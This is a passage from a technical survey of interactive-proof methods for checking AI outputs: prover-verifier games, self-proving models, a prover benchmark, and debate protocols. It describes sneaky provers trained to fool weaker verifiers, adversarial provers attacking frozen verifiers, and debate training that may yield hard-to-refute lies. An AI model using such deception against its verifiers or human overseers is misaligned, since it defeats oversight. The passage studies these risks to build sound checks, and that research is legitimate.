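| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Turns | Class of checkable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game of 2021 | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP |
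| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA |
| Debate | 2 | 1 | Any number | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | 1 | Any number | PSPACE |
| The same with two provers | 2 | 1 | Any number | NEXP |
| Zero-knowledge neural interactive proof | 1 | 3 | Any number | PSPACE |
| The same with two provers | 2 | 3 | Any number | NEXP |

(MA is like NP, except that the verifier may toss coins when it checks the certificate.)

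These complexity classes describe the limits for ideal players, so they allow the verifier any polynomial-time strategy, even one that training is very unlikely to find. To verify every claim in PSPACE, a learned verifier would have to discover something like Shamir's polynomial protocol. A trained network also has a fixed size and learns from a limited number of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day call for theorems about what such learners can verify, which would be more useful here than theorems about abstract machines.

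### Rare claims and moving opponents

Nobody can measure worst-case error on a finite set of examples, because the worst claim may not be among them. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which ordinary training on average error is enough. The main condition is that similar claims have similar error rates. One can then divide the claims into regions so small that the error rate hardly changes within each, and one example from every region will reveal the worst error. With 1,000 regions, the rarest of which contains 1 in 10,000 claims, about 99,000 random examples would cover every region with 95% probability.

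Code doesn't meet this condition, since changing a few characters can break a program. One alternative adds an adversary that looks for the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier does worst. The equilibria stay the same, but the adversary must be able to produce any claim and label it correctly as true or false.

The other difficulty is that the prover adapts to the verifier. In ordinary gradient descent, each network takes a small step that would lower its loss if the other network did not change. Suppose *v* measures how much a verifier trusts confident answers, and *p* how much the prover fakes confidence. Let the verifier's loss be (1 − *v*)² + *p*² and the prover's (*p* − *v*)². The verifier's loss is lowest at *v* = 1 for any fixed *p*, and the prover's is lowest when *p* matches *v*, so the pair ends up at *v* = *p* = 1, where the verifier's loss is 1. A verifier that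 accounted for the prover's response would instead minimise (1 − *v*)² + *v*², which gives *v* = ½ and a loss of ½.

To account for the prover's reaction, the training algorithm must calculate how the prover's best response changes as the verifier's weights change. Calculating this exactly means inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the prover, which is 10¹⁸ entries for a prover with a billion parameters. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) takes less computation because it accounts only for the prover's next training step, but it doesn't always converge. Letting the prover learn much faster than the verifier also helps, because the verifier then always faces something close to the best response.

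Small problems may not need any of this. Anil and colleagues did the reverse in one experiment, updating the verifier five times for each update of the prover, and still got a sound protocol, though the task had only two possible inputs. The experiments in *Neural Interactive Proofs* also used simpler training methods than the theory recommends, so the theorem doesn't show that the trained networks formed a valid protocol. In slides from 2025, Hammond and Adam-Day wrote that training algorithms still needed much improvement.

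### Graphs with about ten points

Their first experiment used 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points each, half of the pairs isomorphic. The prover argued that the two graphs were isomorphic, the opposite of the claim in the coin game at the start. The prover and verifier were small networks in which each point gathers information from its neighbours, one step per layer. The prover had five layers and the verifier two. About 70% of the non-isomorphic pairs take more than two steps to tell apart, so the verifier could not solve the task alone.

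With one prover and several rounds, the verifier learned to judge the pairs of graphs almost perfectly. Verifiers in the one-message game, debate and the two-prover game did not improve. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the difference mainly to the task, which has a simple solution. The verifier names a random point in one graph, the prover names its counterpart in the other, and the verifier compares the two points. A verifier that can't send messages can't use this solution, and a second prover makes it harder to learn.

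The comparison also shows that complexity classes predict little about how well trained protocols perform. The two-prover version has the largest class in the table, but it failed where a single prover succeeded. The task does not need interaction in principle, because the prover could send the whole relabelling in one message. Multiple rounds helped because each message was limited to a pair of points.

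Verifiers gained most from the prover when they were too small to solve the task alone but large enough to learn to use its answers. In the zero-knowledge version, a heavier penalty on the prover mostly reduced how much information leaked.

### Finding bugs in Python programs

The second experiment was closer to the intended use. Its programs came from APPS, a collection of Python exercises with human solutions and automatic tests. For each of 4,877 exercises, Hammond and Adam-Day took one correct solution and one in which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. The altered program had to be valid Python but fail at least one test. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifiers. Both are 2024 models, far weaker than today's. Messages were limited to 150 words.

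The team trained both models by expert iteration. In each of eight rounds, the models generated conversations about a new tenth of the data, and the team then fine-tuned the original models on all the conversations so far that had earned a reward. A verifier earned a reward when its verdict on the program was correct.

All the protocols did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The gain was largest, about 11%, for the multi-round game with either one or two provers.

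An average can hide programs that the verifier never gets right, so Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test program ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Guessing would produce ten errors in a row for only one in 1,024 programs, so most of these errors are systematic. If a verifier always accepts even one faulty program, its soundness error is 1 and the protocol isn't valid, however good the average is. Under most protocols, the verifier always misjudged clearly fewer programs than the verifier trained alone did, and it misjudged the fewest under the version with two provers. Training without a prover had made the verifier get most programs either nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

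The solo verifier and the debate verifier both rejected too many correct programs, and expert iteration made this worse. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of correct programs and rejects 90% of faulty ones. Expert iteration trains the next version on the conversations in which the verifier is right. Half the programs are correct, but 75% of these conversations end in rejection. Debate probably has an additional problem with code, because a prover arguing for rejection needs to point to only one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line.

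To correct this, the team tried "stabilised" training. At first, 80% of the verifier's training conversations ended with the true answer in place of the verifier's own guess, and this share fell steadily to zero. Every protocol then had fewer programs that the verifier always misjudged, and debate improved the most. Average accuracy rose for some protocols and fell for others. The solo verifier became much more accurate, which suggests that part of the original 11% came from a poorly trained baseline.

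Even before fine-tuning, verifiers judged programs better at every level of difficulty when they could question the prover, so training isn't the only source of the gain. The conversations look more like ordinary discussion than a protocol with a clever test. After training, one verifier asked how a program handled ties, negative numbers, the start of a loop and a list with one element, and accepted after the prover gave four short assurances.

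The verifiers also sometimes skipped checks they could have made. One exercise was to find *N* numbers such that the medians of all runs of consecutive numbers average between *N* − 1 and *N* + 1. In a debate from before training, the prover arguing against the program offered a supposed counterexample for *N* = 4 and listed its ten medians. The verifier rejected the program, even though those medians average 4.4, which is within the required range of 3 to 5.

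These results describe how a verifier performs against the provers it trained with. A new prover trained specifically to defeat the frozen verifier might do much better, as in the attacks that Anil's team ran. The protocol takes little compute to run, since the verifier is a small model that asks a few questions, but the protocol has no bound on its soundness error. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety. They also point out that the method trains a strong model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill might work on people.

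### The accuracy cost of checkable answers

As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes, researchers have mainly used prover-verifier games in training, to make a model's output easier for a weaker verifier to check. The best-known example is a 2024 study by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained language models to write checkable solutions to school mathematics problems. They used the one-message game and repeated the training over several rounds. During training, the prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

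The prover trained in the game reached 60% accuracy, while a model trained only to be correct reached 80%. Kirchner's team called this gap the legibility tax. It arises at least partly because one model has to both solve the problem and convince the verifier. A correct solution that the small verifier can't follow earns little reward, so the prover has to give up some accuracy to be convincing.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first train a solver only to get the right answer, then leave it fixed and train a translator to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must write a convincing solution that ends in a different answer. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, whichever role produced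 them.

To discourage the translator from making the solver's mistakes look convincing, in the faithful role it is rewarded for persuading the verifier when the solver was right and penalized when the solver was wrong. This requires training problems with known answers. Kim and Lee prove that a verifier-led equilibrium of this game yields a complete and sound verifier and a translator that always keeps the solver's answer. As before, the proof doesn't guarantee that training reaches the equilibrium.

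They tested the method with Llama-2-7B as solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier, on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it preserved almost all of the solver's accuracy. The sneaky role needed more training in the second round to find solutions that fooled the verifier, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust.

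The comparison may exaggerate the benefit because the ordinary prover had to write its final solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. The translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to check. An even smaller verifier, with half a billion parameters, led to little visible improvement.

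"Faithful" here means only that the translator keeps the solver's final answer. The text may not describe how the solver found that answer, and separating the translator from the solver makes such a description less likely, because the translator is rewarded for any argument for that answer that the verifier accepts. The verifier's training labels also depend only on the final answer, so even a perfectly trained verifier would certify the answer, not each step of the argument.

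### Several rounds since 2024

No later system appears to have trained both a prover and a verifier to question each other over many rounds on a larger scale. Some recent work trains only one of them, or neither. In *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a learned verifier checks a model's reasoning while the model is still writing it, and its feedback affects what the model writes next. This creates a training problem that doesn't arise when the prover sends a single message. The verifier's feedback may make the reasoning quite different from the finished solutions it was trained on, so its accuracy may not carry over.

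*Trust but Verify* uses existing models without further training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The system treats an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. The system marked 77% of the answers as reliable. Accuracy on those answers was 84.2%, about 30 percentage points higher than on the rest. With GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the system marked only 43% of the answers as reliable, but 97.6% of those were correct. The first pair needed about three model calls per question, so most conversations were short.

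On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the answers accepted with weaker pairs of models were sometimes no more accurate than the rejected ones, and sometimes less accurate. More rounds might not help, because repetition reduces the soundness error only if the verifier has some chance of catching each false claim, and a verifier that doesn't know the subject may have none.

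## Models that prove their answers to a fixed verifier

A trained verifier has an unknown soundness error. Researchers can instead write the verifier by hand, prove it sound, and train only the prover. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a prover trained this way a self-proving model. It answers a question and then tries to prove the answer correct to an ordinary program, which accepts or rejects the answer.

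### Sound on every input, convincing on most

In a task where every input has one right answer, completeness and soundness hold for every input, even if a cheating prover knows the verifier's code, and neither guarantee depends on the trained model. Training changes only the model's verifiability, which is the probability that the model answers a randomly drawn input correctly and convinces the verifier. Because this probability is averaged over inputs, the model may fail every time on some of them. Amit and colleagues use an average because a classical protocol gives no guarantee for a prover that is almost honest, and training can't be expected to produce a perfect one. A model with verifiability *β* gives the right answer with probability at least *β* − *s*, where *s* is the verifier's soundness error.

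The verifier checks each answer, whereas a user can't tell from a benchmark score of 90% which answers are wrong. If the model is poorly trained, the verifier rejects more of its answers, but the bound on the probability of accepting a wrong one stays the same.

### A certificate for the greatest common divisor

In the paper's experiment, a model computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and sends the coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 1·212 − 1·159 = 53 and that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so 53 is the greatest.

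The verifier rejects every wrong answer, whatever coefficients come with it, so the soundness error is zero. It rejects 51 because 51 doesn't divide 212. The number 1 divides both 212 and 159, but the verifier rejects it because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no coefficients produce 1.

In this exchange, the verifier uses no randomness and asks no questions, and the model sends everything in a single message, so the proof is an NP certificate. For numbers this small, the verifier could easily compute the answer itself, since Euclid's algorithm finds 53 in two divisions. The definition of a self-proving model allows any number of rounds, but the experiment tests only whether a network can learn to write certificates.

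### Learning from accepted conversations

The first training method, transcript learning, imitates an honest prover:

1. An honest prover program talks to the verifier about randomly drawn inputs, and the trainer saves the conversations that the verifier accepts.
2. For each token that the prover sent, the trainer computes the probability *α* that the model would have produced it, given the conversation up to that point.
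3. The trainer adjusts the model's weights to make the whole conversation more likely, and moves on to the next one.

With *k* prover tokens and a learning rate *λ*, the adjustment is

*λ* · (*α*₁·*α*₂·…·*α*ₖ) · (∇log *α*₁ + ∇log *α*₂ + … + ∇log *α*ₖ),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The product is the probability that the model reproduces every prover token. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. The whole expression, apart from *λ*, is the gradient of that product.

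The method therefore maximises the model's agreement with the saved conversations, which can be lower than its verifiability. For example, 46 and 39 have greatest common divisor 1, and the verifier accepts either −11 and 13 or 28 and −33 as coefficients. A model that sends the second pair gets no credit if the saved conversation contains the first.

The trainer needs example conversations between an honest prover and the verifier. These are easy to generate with a doubly efficient protocol, because the honest prover runs in polynomial time. Otherwise, the trainer can sometimes build the proof first and derive the question from it. For example, some cryptographic systems need a large prime *p* together with the prime factors of *p* − 1, which are generally hard to find. It is easier to choose the factors, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime, as with 2·3·7 + 1 = 43. Amit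 and colleagues warn that questions made this way contain patterns from the generator, and the model may learn those patterns instead of a method that works on other inputs.

### When this training provably works

The convergence theorem for transcript learning makes three assumptions. First, agreement is a concave function of the weights, so that climbing uphill always leads to the highest point, and the gradient of log *α* never exceeds some length *L*. Second, some setting of the weights within distance *B* of zero achieves an agreement of at least 1 − *ε*/2. Third, the prover sends at most *C* tokens. Training on

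*N* = 4*C*²*B*²*L*²/*ε*²

conversations, with a suitable learning rate, then gives an expected verifiability of at least 1 − *ε*.

The proof uses a standard result about gradient ascent. If no step's gradient is longer than *G*, the expected shortfall after *N* steps is at most *BG*/√*N*. Here *G* is *CL*, because each of the *C* tokens contributes at most *L*, and the stated *N* makes this bound *ε*/2. The best available model accounts for the other *ε*/2. Under this bound, doubling the number of prover tokens quadruples the number of training conversations required.

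Concavity doesn't hold for neural networks in general, as the paper acknowledges, so the theorem explains the method but doesn't guarantee that it works on a real model. The second assumption is also stricter than it looks, because if the honest prover picks at random among ten equally good proofs, no model can agree with it more than 10% of the time, even if the verifier accepts everything the model sends.

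### Learning from the verifier's decision

The other method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no honest prover:

1. The model answers a randomly drawn input.
2. The trainer runs the verifier's code to produce each query, and the model replies.
3. If the verifier accepts, the trainer makes every token that the model sent more likely. If it rejects, the weights stay as they are.

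Amit and colleagues prove that the average adjustment points exactly in the direction that raises verifiability fastest, but they don't prove that the method converges. The verifier gives only one bit of feedback, at the end of the conversation, so a model that never convinces it learns nothing. The trainer therefore usually has to start with transcript learning.

A later version of the paper describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of this method. However, the reward often comes from comparing the model's answer with a known one. That works during training, but a user with a new question has no known answer to check against.

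### What the small model learned

The team trained a network with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

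(The paper also gives the result with verifier feedback as 79.3%, and the verifiability of the model it started from as 40% or 48%.)

The run with verifier feedback took over a month on one GPU, while the runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each. In the runs with intermediate steps, the training text included the first few lines of Euclid's algorithm before the coefficients. A simple program strips these lines from the message, so the verifier never receives them. The models also proved answers for number pairs that need more steps than the training text showed, so they weren't just writing out the algorithm line by line.

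The verifier accepts only correct answers, but the answers it rejects are often correct too. After plain transcript learning, it rejected 39.7% of answers, and about 97% of those were correct. With intermediate steps, it rejected 4%, of which about 65% were correct. A rejection therefore mainly shows that the model failed to prove its answer.

The proof also doesn't show how the model found the answer. In the training text, the greatest common divisor comes before the steps of Euclid's algorithm, so the model writes its answer before any of the steps that appear to lead to it.

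### Large models as provers

Current language models can attempt such proofs without special training if their instructions include the protocol. Merlin-Bench, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues, tests this in three tiers. The first has 36 single-certificate cases, the second has 40 interactive cases, and the third has 24 tasks for existing checkers: Lean for mathematical proofs, Dafny for programs, and DRAT for proofs that a logical formula has no solution. An agent has 600 seconds per case to read the task, write code and wait for the verifier. It gets one attempt, which ends if the verifier rejects.

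In 20 of the 40 interactive cases, the verifier sends all its challenges at once. The other 20 use sumcheck or protocols built on the same idea, and require between 63 and 990 successive challenges.

Some of the short cases don't need interaction. In seven, the agent has to prove that a graph contains a cycle through every point, and the cycle would be a certificate. In six others, the agent has to show that a circuit has many different outputs, but the circuits have at most 12 input bits, so the verifier could try every input (at most 4,096). These cases still test whether an agent can carry out a protocol correctly.

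### Twenty-four hidden coins

One case uses the coin game from the first section on much larger graphs. The first graph is a prism, two rings of *r* points with each point joined to its partner in the other ring. The second is a Möbius ladder, a single ring of 2*r* points with each point joined to the one opposite. The number *r* is odd and between 701 and 1,001. Every point in either graph touches three lines, so counting the lines can't tell the graphs apart.

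The verifier tosses all 24 coins at once, sends 24 shuffled graphs in one message, and accepts only if the agent correctly names the source of every graph. Guessing would succeed 1 time in 16.8 million.

The agent can tell the graphs apart by trying to colour the points black and white so that every line joins two different colours. For example, when *r* = 5, it can number the Möbius ladder's points 0 to 9 around the ring and colour the even ones black and the odd ones white. Neighbours on the ring differ by 1 and opposite points differ by 5, so every line joins an even number to an odd one. The prism can't be coloured this way because each of its rings has five points, and two colours can't alternate around a ring with an odd number of points. Shuffling doesn't affect whether a colouring exists, and a short program can test each graph in one pass.

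An agent with the right idea can still fail by mixing up the order of the graphs or sending a badly formatted reply.

In other cases, the structure is harder to see. One requires a sum over 2³⁸⁴ combinations, too many to add up directly, but the terms factor so that the total equals a product of 384 sums with two terms each. The agent has to notice this factorization before it can begin.

### How the models did

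The table gives the results of single runs.

| Model | Certificates (36) | Interactive (40) | Existing checkers (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
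| GLM 5.3 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Sol passed 24 interactive cases, above its three-run average of 21. The standard deviation over three runs was 2.6 for Sol and 0.6 for Terra, so differences of two or three cases between models may be noise. The software around the model also matters, as DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 12 interactive cases in DeepSeek's own agent software and 7 in OpenAI's Codex.

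The selection of cases may slightly favour Sol, because the team kept a case only if Sol could complete it when given the solution and at least one weaker model failed without the solution. The ten models don't include the strongest ones available in December 2026, which would probably pass more cases.

### Wrong methods and spoiled attempts

In the runs that Shu and colleagues analysed, Sol failed 16 interactive cases and Terra failed 31. Apart from the near misses mentioned in the first section, Sol lacked an adequate method in 8 of these cases and Terra in 24.

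Execution errors, such as a malformed message, a lost record of the verifier's challenges or a forbidden file access, occurred in 7 of Sol's 16 failures and 18 of Terra's 31, sometimes alongside a wrong method. Sol's failed attempts lasted 532 seconds on average, close to the limit, compared with 436 for Terra's.

General advice on method, such as looking for a property that shuffling can't change, didn't raise Terra's score of 9. It reduced the cases in which Terra lacked an adequate method from 24 to 18, but the cases in which Terra had one and still failed rose from 7 to 13. The practical advice that raised the score to 14 reduced execution errors only from 45% of cases to 37.5%.

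Both models depended on running code. On 18 of the single-certificate cases, Sol passed 12 and Terra passed 10 with tools, but each passed only 2 without them. The team didn't repeat this test on the interactive cases, but tools presumably matter at least as much there, because an agent may have to calculate hundreds of polynomials in sequence.

Some of the skill seems to carry over to practical checkers. The team had each model write a study guide based on its attempts at the first two tiers, and compared it with a guide written without those attempts. On 48 tasks in Lean, Dafny and DRAT, Sol's pass rate rose from 65% to 73% and Terra's from 36% to 43%. Terra reached 51% with Sol's guide. Results varied considerably between runs, and on an outside set of Dafny tasks Sol did slightly worse with its guide.

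Every claim in the benchmark is true, so the agent never has to determine which side to argue. Shu and colleagues propose a harder version in which the agent faces two verifiers, one for the claim and one for its opposite, and scores only if exactly one accepts. For graphs, the second verifier would require a relabelling that turns one graph into the other. The accepted side would reveal the right answer, with an error probability of at most about 1 in 4 million, so nobody would need to know the answer beforehand. The published scores don't use this version.

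### Claims that a program can check

These methods require an exact definition of a right answer, a known protocol for proving it, and verifier code that implements the protocol without mistakes. Amit and colleagues relax the first requirement a little by allowing answers within a set distance of the right one, such as a count of primes that is off by at most 100, but the distance still needs a formula. They also train a separate model for each task and leave a single model that can satisfy many verifiers to future work.

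Proof checkers such as Lean considerably widen the range of claims a model can prove to a fixed verifier, because one program can check proofs of any statement in its formal language. Amit and colleagues count models that write Lean proofs as self-proving models. The difficulty is then in translating a request into a formal statement, and a person still has to judge whether the statement matches what the customer meant. For example, if a customer asks for a program that sorts a list, and the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and a sound verifier will accept the proof.

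## Two models debating a computation that relies on human judgment

A proof checker can't determine whether a contract clause is ambiguous or a medical study is badly designed, so somebody has to read the clause or the study. A long argument may contain thousands of such steps, and asking a person about every one would be impractical. Theorists model this as a computation that consults an oracle, a source of answers that the protocol can't see inside. The oracle can stand for a human judge, a database, a sensor or a web search. The verifier may also consult it, but only a few times.

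When two provers argue opposite sides, asking people a few questions can be enough to certify that an answer follows from the judgments they would give if asked about every step. The debate doesn't certify how the model arrived at the answer.

### Why one prover is not enough

Suppose a prover claims that none of a contract's 1,000 clauses contains a loophole, and only a lawyer can tell whether a given clause does. The verifier can show the lawyer only 50 clauses. If exactly one clause has a loophole, a random sample of 50 misses it 95% of the time. Questioning the prover doesn't help, because a dishonest prover can give the same replies that an honest one would give about a flawless contract, so the two conversations differ only if the lawyer sees the clause with the loophole.

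Sumcheck would catch a single wrong number, but only because the verifier can evaluate a polynomial at a random point. This doesn't work for human judgment, because a lawyer can judge clause 17 and clause 18 but not a point between them.

If the oracle can answer 2ⁿ different questions instead of 1,000, the same argument shows that IP = PSPACE fails for some oracles. A computer with polynomial memory can ask the oracle every question in turn, but a polynomial-time verifier with one prover will almost certainly miss a single bad answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give this failure as the reason the classical theorems don't extend to human judgment.

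A theorem relativizes if it stays true no matter which oracle the computation, the provers and the verifier can consult. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute thinks an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues also make, is that developers who train a model to follow human intentions rely mainly on people's judgments of its outputs. Nobody can write those judgments down as a formula, so a protocol that needs the formula won't work.

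This seems too strong as a general rule. Proofs of a forward pass don't relativize, yet they can show a user which network produced an answer. The rule also requires a protocol that works for every oracle, including one that answers at random, and human judgment is more regular than random answers. Chen and colleagues use this regularity to avoid needing the second prover in some cases, as the next section describes. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE could apply to people, because the verifier would in effect have to read the human judge's code. But they leave open whether some weaker assumption about the judge could help.

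### Adding an opponent

An opponent makes the contract easy to check. It names the bad clause, and the lawyer reads only that one.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through debate. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which gave the most useful true information. One model's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play and a polynomial-time judge, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. Every such problem has the form "there is a first statement such that for every reply there is another statement, and so on, such that a quick final check succeeds". One model, the prover, chooses the statements, and its opponent chooses the replies. The argument still holds if the final check queries an oracle, so the theorem relativizes.

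They illustrate it with counting primes. Suppose the prover claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six.

1. The prover has to say how many lie in each half. It claims four up to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, where there are two.
2. The opponent picks 9 to 16. The prover claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
3. The opponent picks 13 to 16. The prover claims one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16.
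4. The opponent picks 15 and 16. The prover claims that 15 is prime.
5. The judge finds that 15 = 3·5, and the opponent wins.

The counts claimed for the two halves must add up to the previous total, so if that total is false, at least one of the two counts is also false. Counting the primes up to 2ⁿ takes *n* rounds, and the judge only has to add counts and test one number for primality.

This resembles the search for the first wrong operation when two providers disagree, except that the honest provider in that search only had to run the computation once. Here the opponent has to count the primes itself to find which half contains the error, and that would take far too long for numbers with a thousand bits. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both models have unlimited computing power.

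For actual models, Irving and colleagues rely on a different claim, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting. Chen and colleagues doubt that it always will. They add that debate needs two equally capable models with the right incentives, and that at least one must be truthful. Supporters of debate don't have to assume that a truthful model already exists, since training should produce one if telling the truth wins debates. But if some lies are too hard to refute, the same training will produce models that tell them.

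### Disputing one step

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues removes the need for unlimited computing power. Its doubly efficient debate works like this:

1. The prover writes out every step of the computation, including the oracle's answers, which it predicts.
2. The opponent names one step that it considers wrong and the earlier steps on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those steps and checks the disputed one, consulting the oracle if necessary.

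If the final answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the steps before it, and the opponent can find that step by repeating the computation. If every step is right, no objection succeeds. So if the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, an honest side wins every time, even against a model with unlimited computing power.

For a computation of *T* steps with oracle questions of length *l*, each honest model needs time proportional to *T* log *T*. The judge needs time proportional to *l* log *T* and asks the oracle at most one question. Without an opponent, the prover could still send the whole computation, but the judge would have to check every step.

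The theorem allows cross-examination, so the judge can read selected parts of the debate and all parties can question separate copies of each model. Questioning a separate copy of a language model only requires removing the earlier messages from its context. Without cross-examination, the models can repeatedly halve the part of the computation in dispute. The judge's time is then proportional to the memory the computation uses times log *T*.

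Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits the judge must read. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. For a million gates, that is 20 bits to learn which gate the opponent disputes and three to read the gate's output and its two inputs. Any function that depends on all *n* bits of its input requires at least about log₂ *n* bits, so the judge can't do much better. With some technical allowances, the problems that debate can settle in principle are exactly those for which the judge needs to read a number of bits proportional to log *n*. These results again assume provers with unlimited computing power, and a single step of human reasoning may take far longer to judge than a logic gate.

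### When people give different answers

If a hundred people judge whether a study has a serious flaw, some will say yes and others no, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the oracle as random. At each step, the prover states the probability of a yes, and the models then draw an answer so that the computation can continue. Separate copies of the two models each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the numbers, keeps the fractional part of the sum, and takes the answer as yes if that part is no larger than the stated probability. If either number is truly random, the result is too, which prevents either side from steering the draw.

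In one example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. The model's instructions are to find studies, leave out those with clear flaws in their methods, and combine the rest statistically. Suppose the prover leaves out a study and states that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent disputes this, the debate stops there and human raters examine that study. The prover wins if the share of raters who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise the opponent wins.

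The required accuracy depends on how much small errors add up. A computation is *K*-Lipschitz if changing every oracle probability by at most *δ* changes the probability of the final answer by less than *Kδ*. If an argument needs 1,000 independent yes answers, each with a probability of 99.9%, it succeeds 37% of the time. Raising each probability by 0.1 percentage points makes success certain, so *K* must be more than 630. If the argument needs only a majority of the 1,000 answers to be yes, and each is yes with a probability of 90%, *K* is at most 2.5.

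For a *K*-Lipschitz computation, the theorem guarantees that an honest prover with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and that a false claim wins against an honest opponent with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate reduces both error probabilities. The number of questions the judge asks the oracle is proportional to *K*² and doesn't depend on the length of the computation.

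This number can still be enormous. With the constants in the paper, the judge takes 192*d*² ln 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. Even when *K* = 1, this means about 20 million human judgments of a single step, because the judge has to check a probability to within a sixth of a percentage point. A machine-checked version of the theorem uses different constants, and better constants might reduce the number considerably.

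The theorem also assumes that the models can predict human judgments very accurately. During training, only the judge's questions go to real people. After training, nobody is asked, and users trust the prover's answer unless the opponent objects.

Finally, the prover has to write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. For a large change to a program, it would have to explain why every part works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance.

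### Flaws that neither side can find

A recursive debate would be much shorter. The prover would state a few subclaims and expand only the one the opponent disputes, as in the prime-counting example. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem with this approach, which it calls obfuscated arguments.

Suppose *x* is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and the prover claims that *x* is prime. It divides the possible factors up to √*x* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both models can quickly verify that *x* isn't prime, so they know that one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, they would have to factor *x*, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If the opponent guesses a range in every round, the debate reaches a single number after about 300 rounds, and that number has about a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of being a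 factor.

The judge could run the fast test here, but most human reasoning has no such test. Arguments of this kind also arose on their own in the experiments Barnes and Christiano reported. When the opponent fails to find a flaw, the judge can't automatically side with either the prover or the opponent, because the argument may be obfuscated, or it may be correct but just as long and hard to check.

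### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. The opponent becomes an estimator, which states how likely it considers each subclaim to be true:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
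3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim. If they contradict the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover earns a reward in proportion to the gap. If they contradict it in the other direction, the prover loses by the same rule.
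5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

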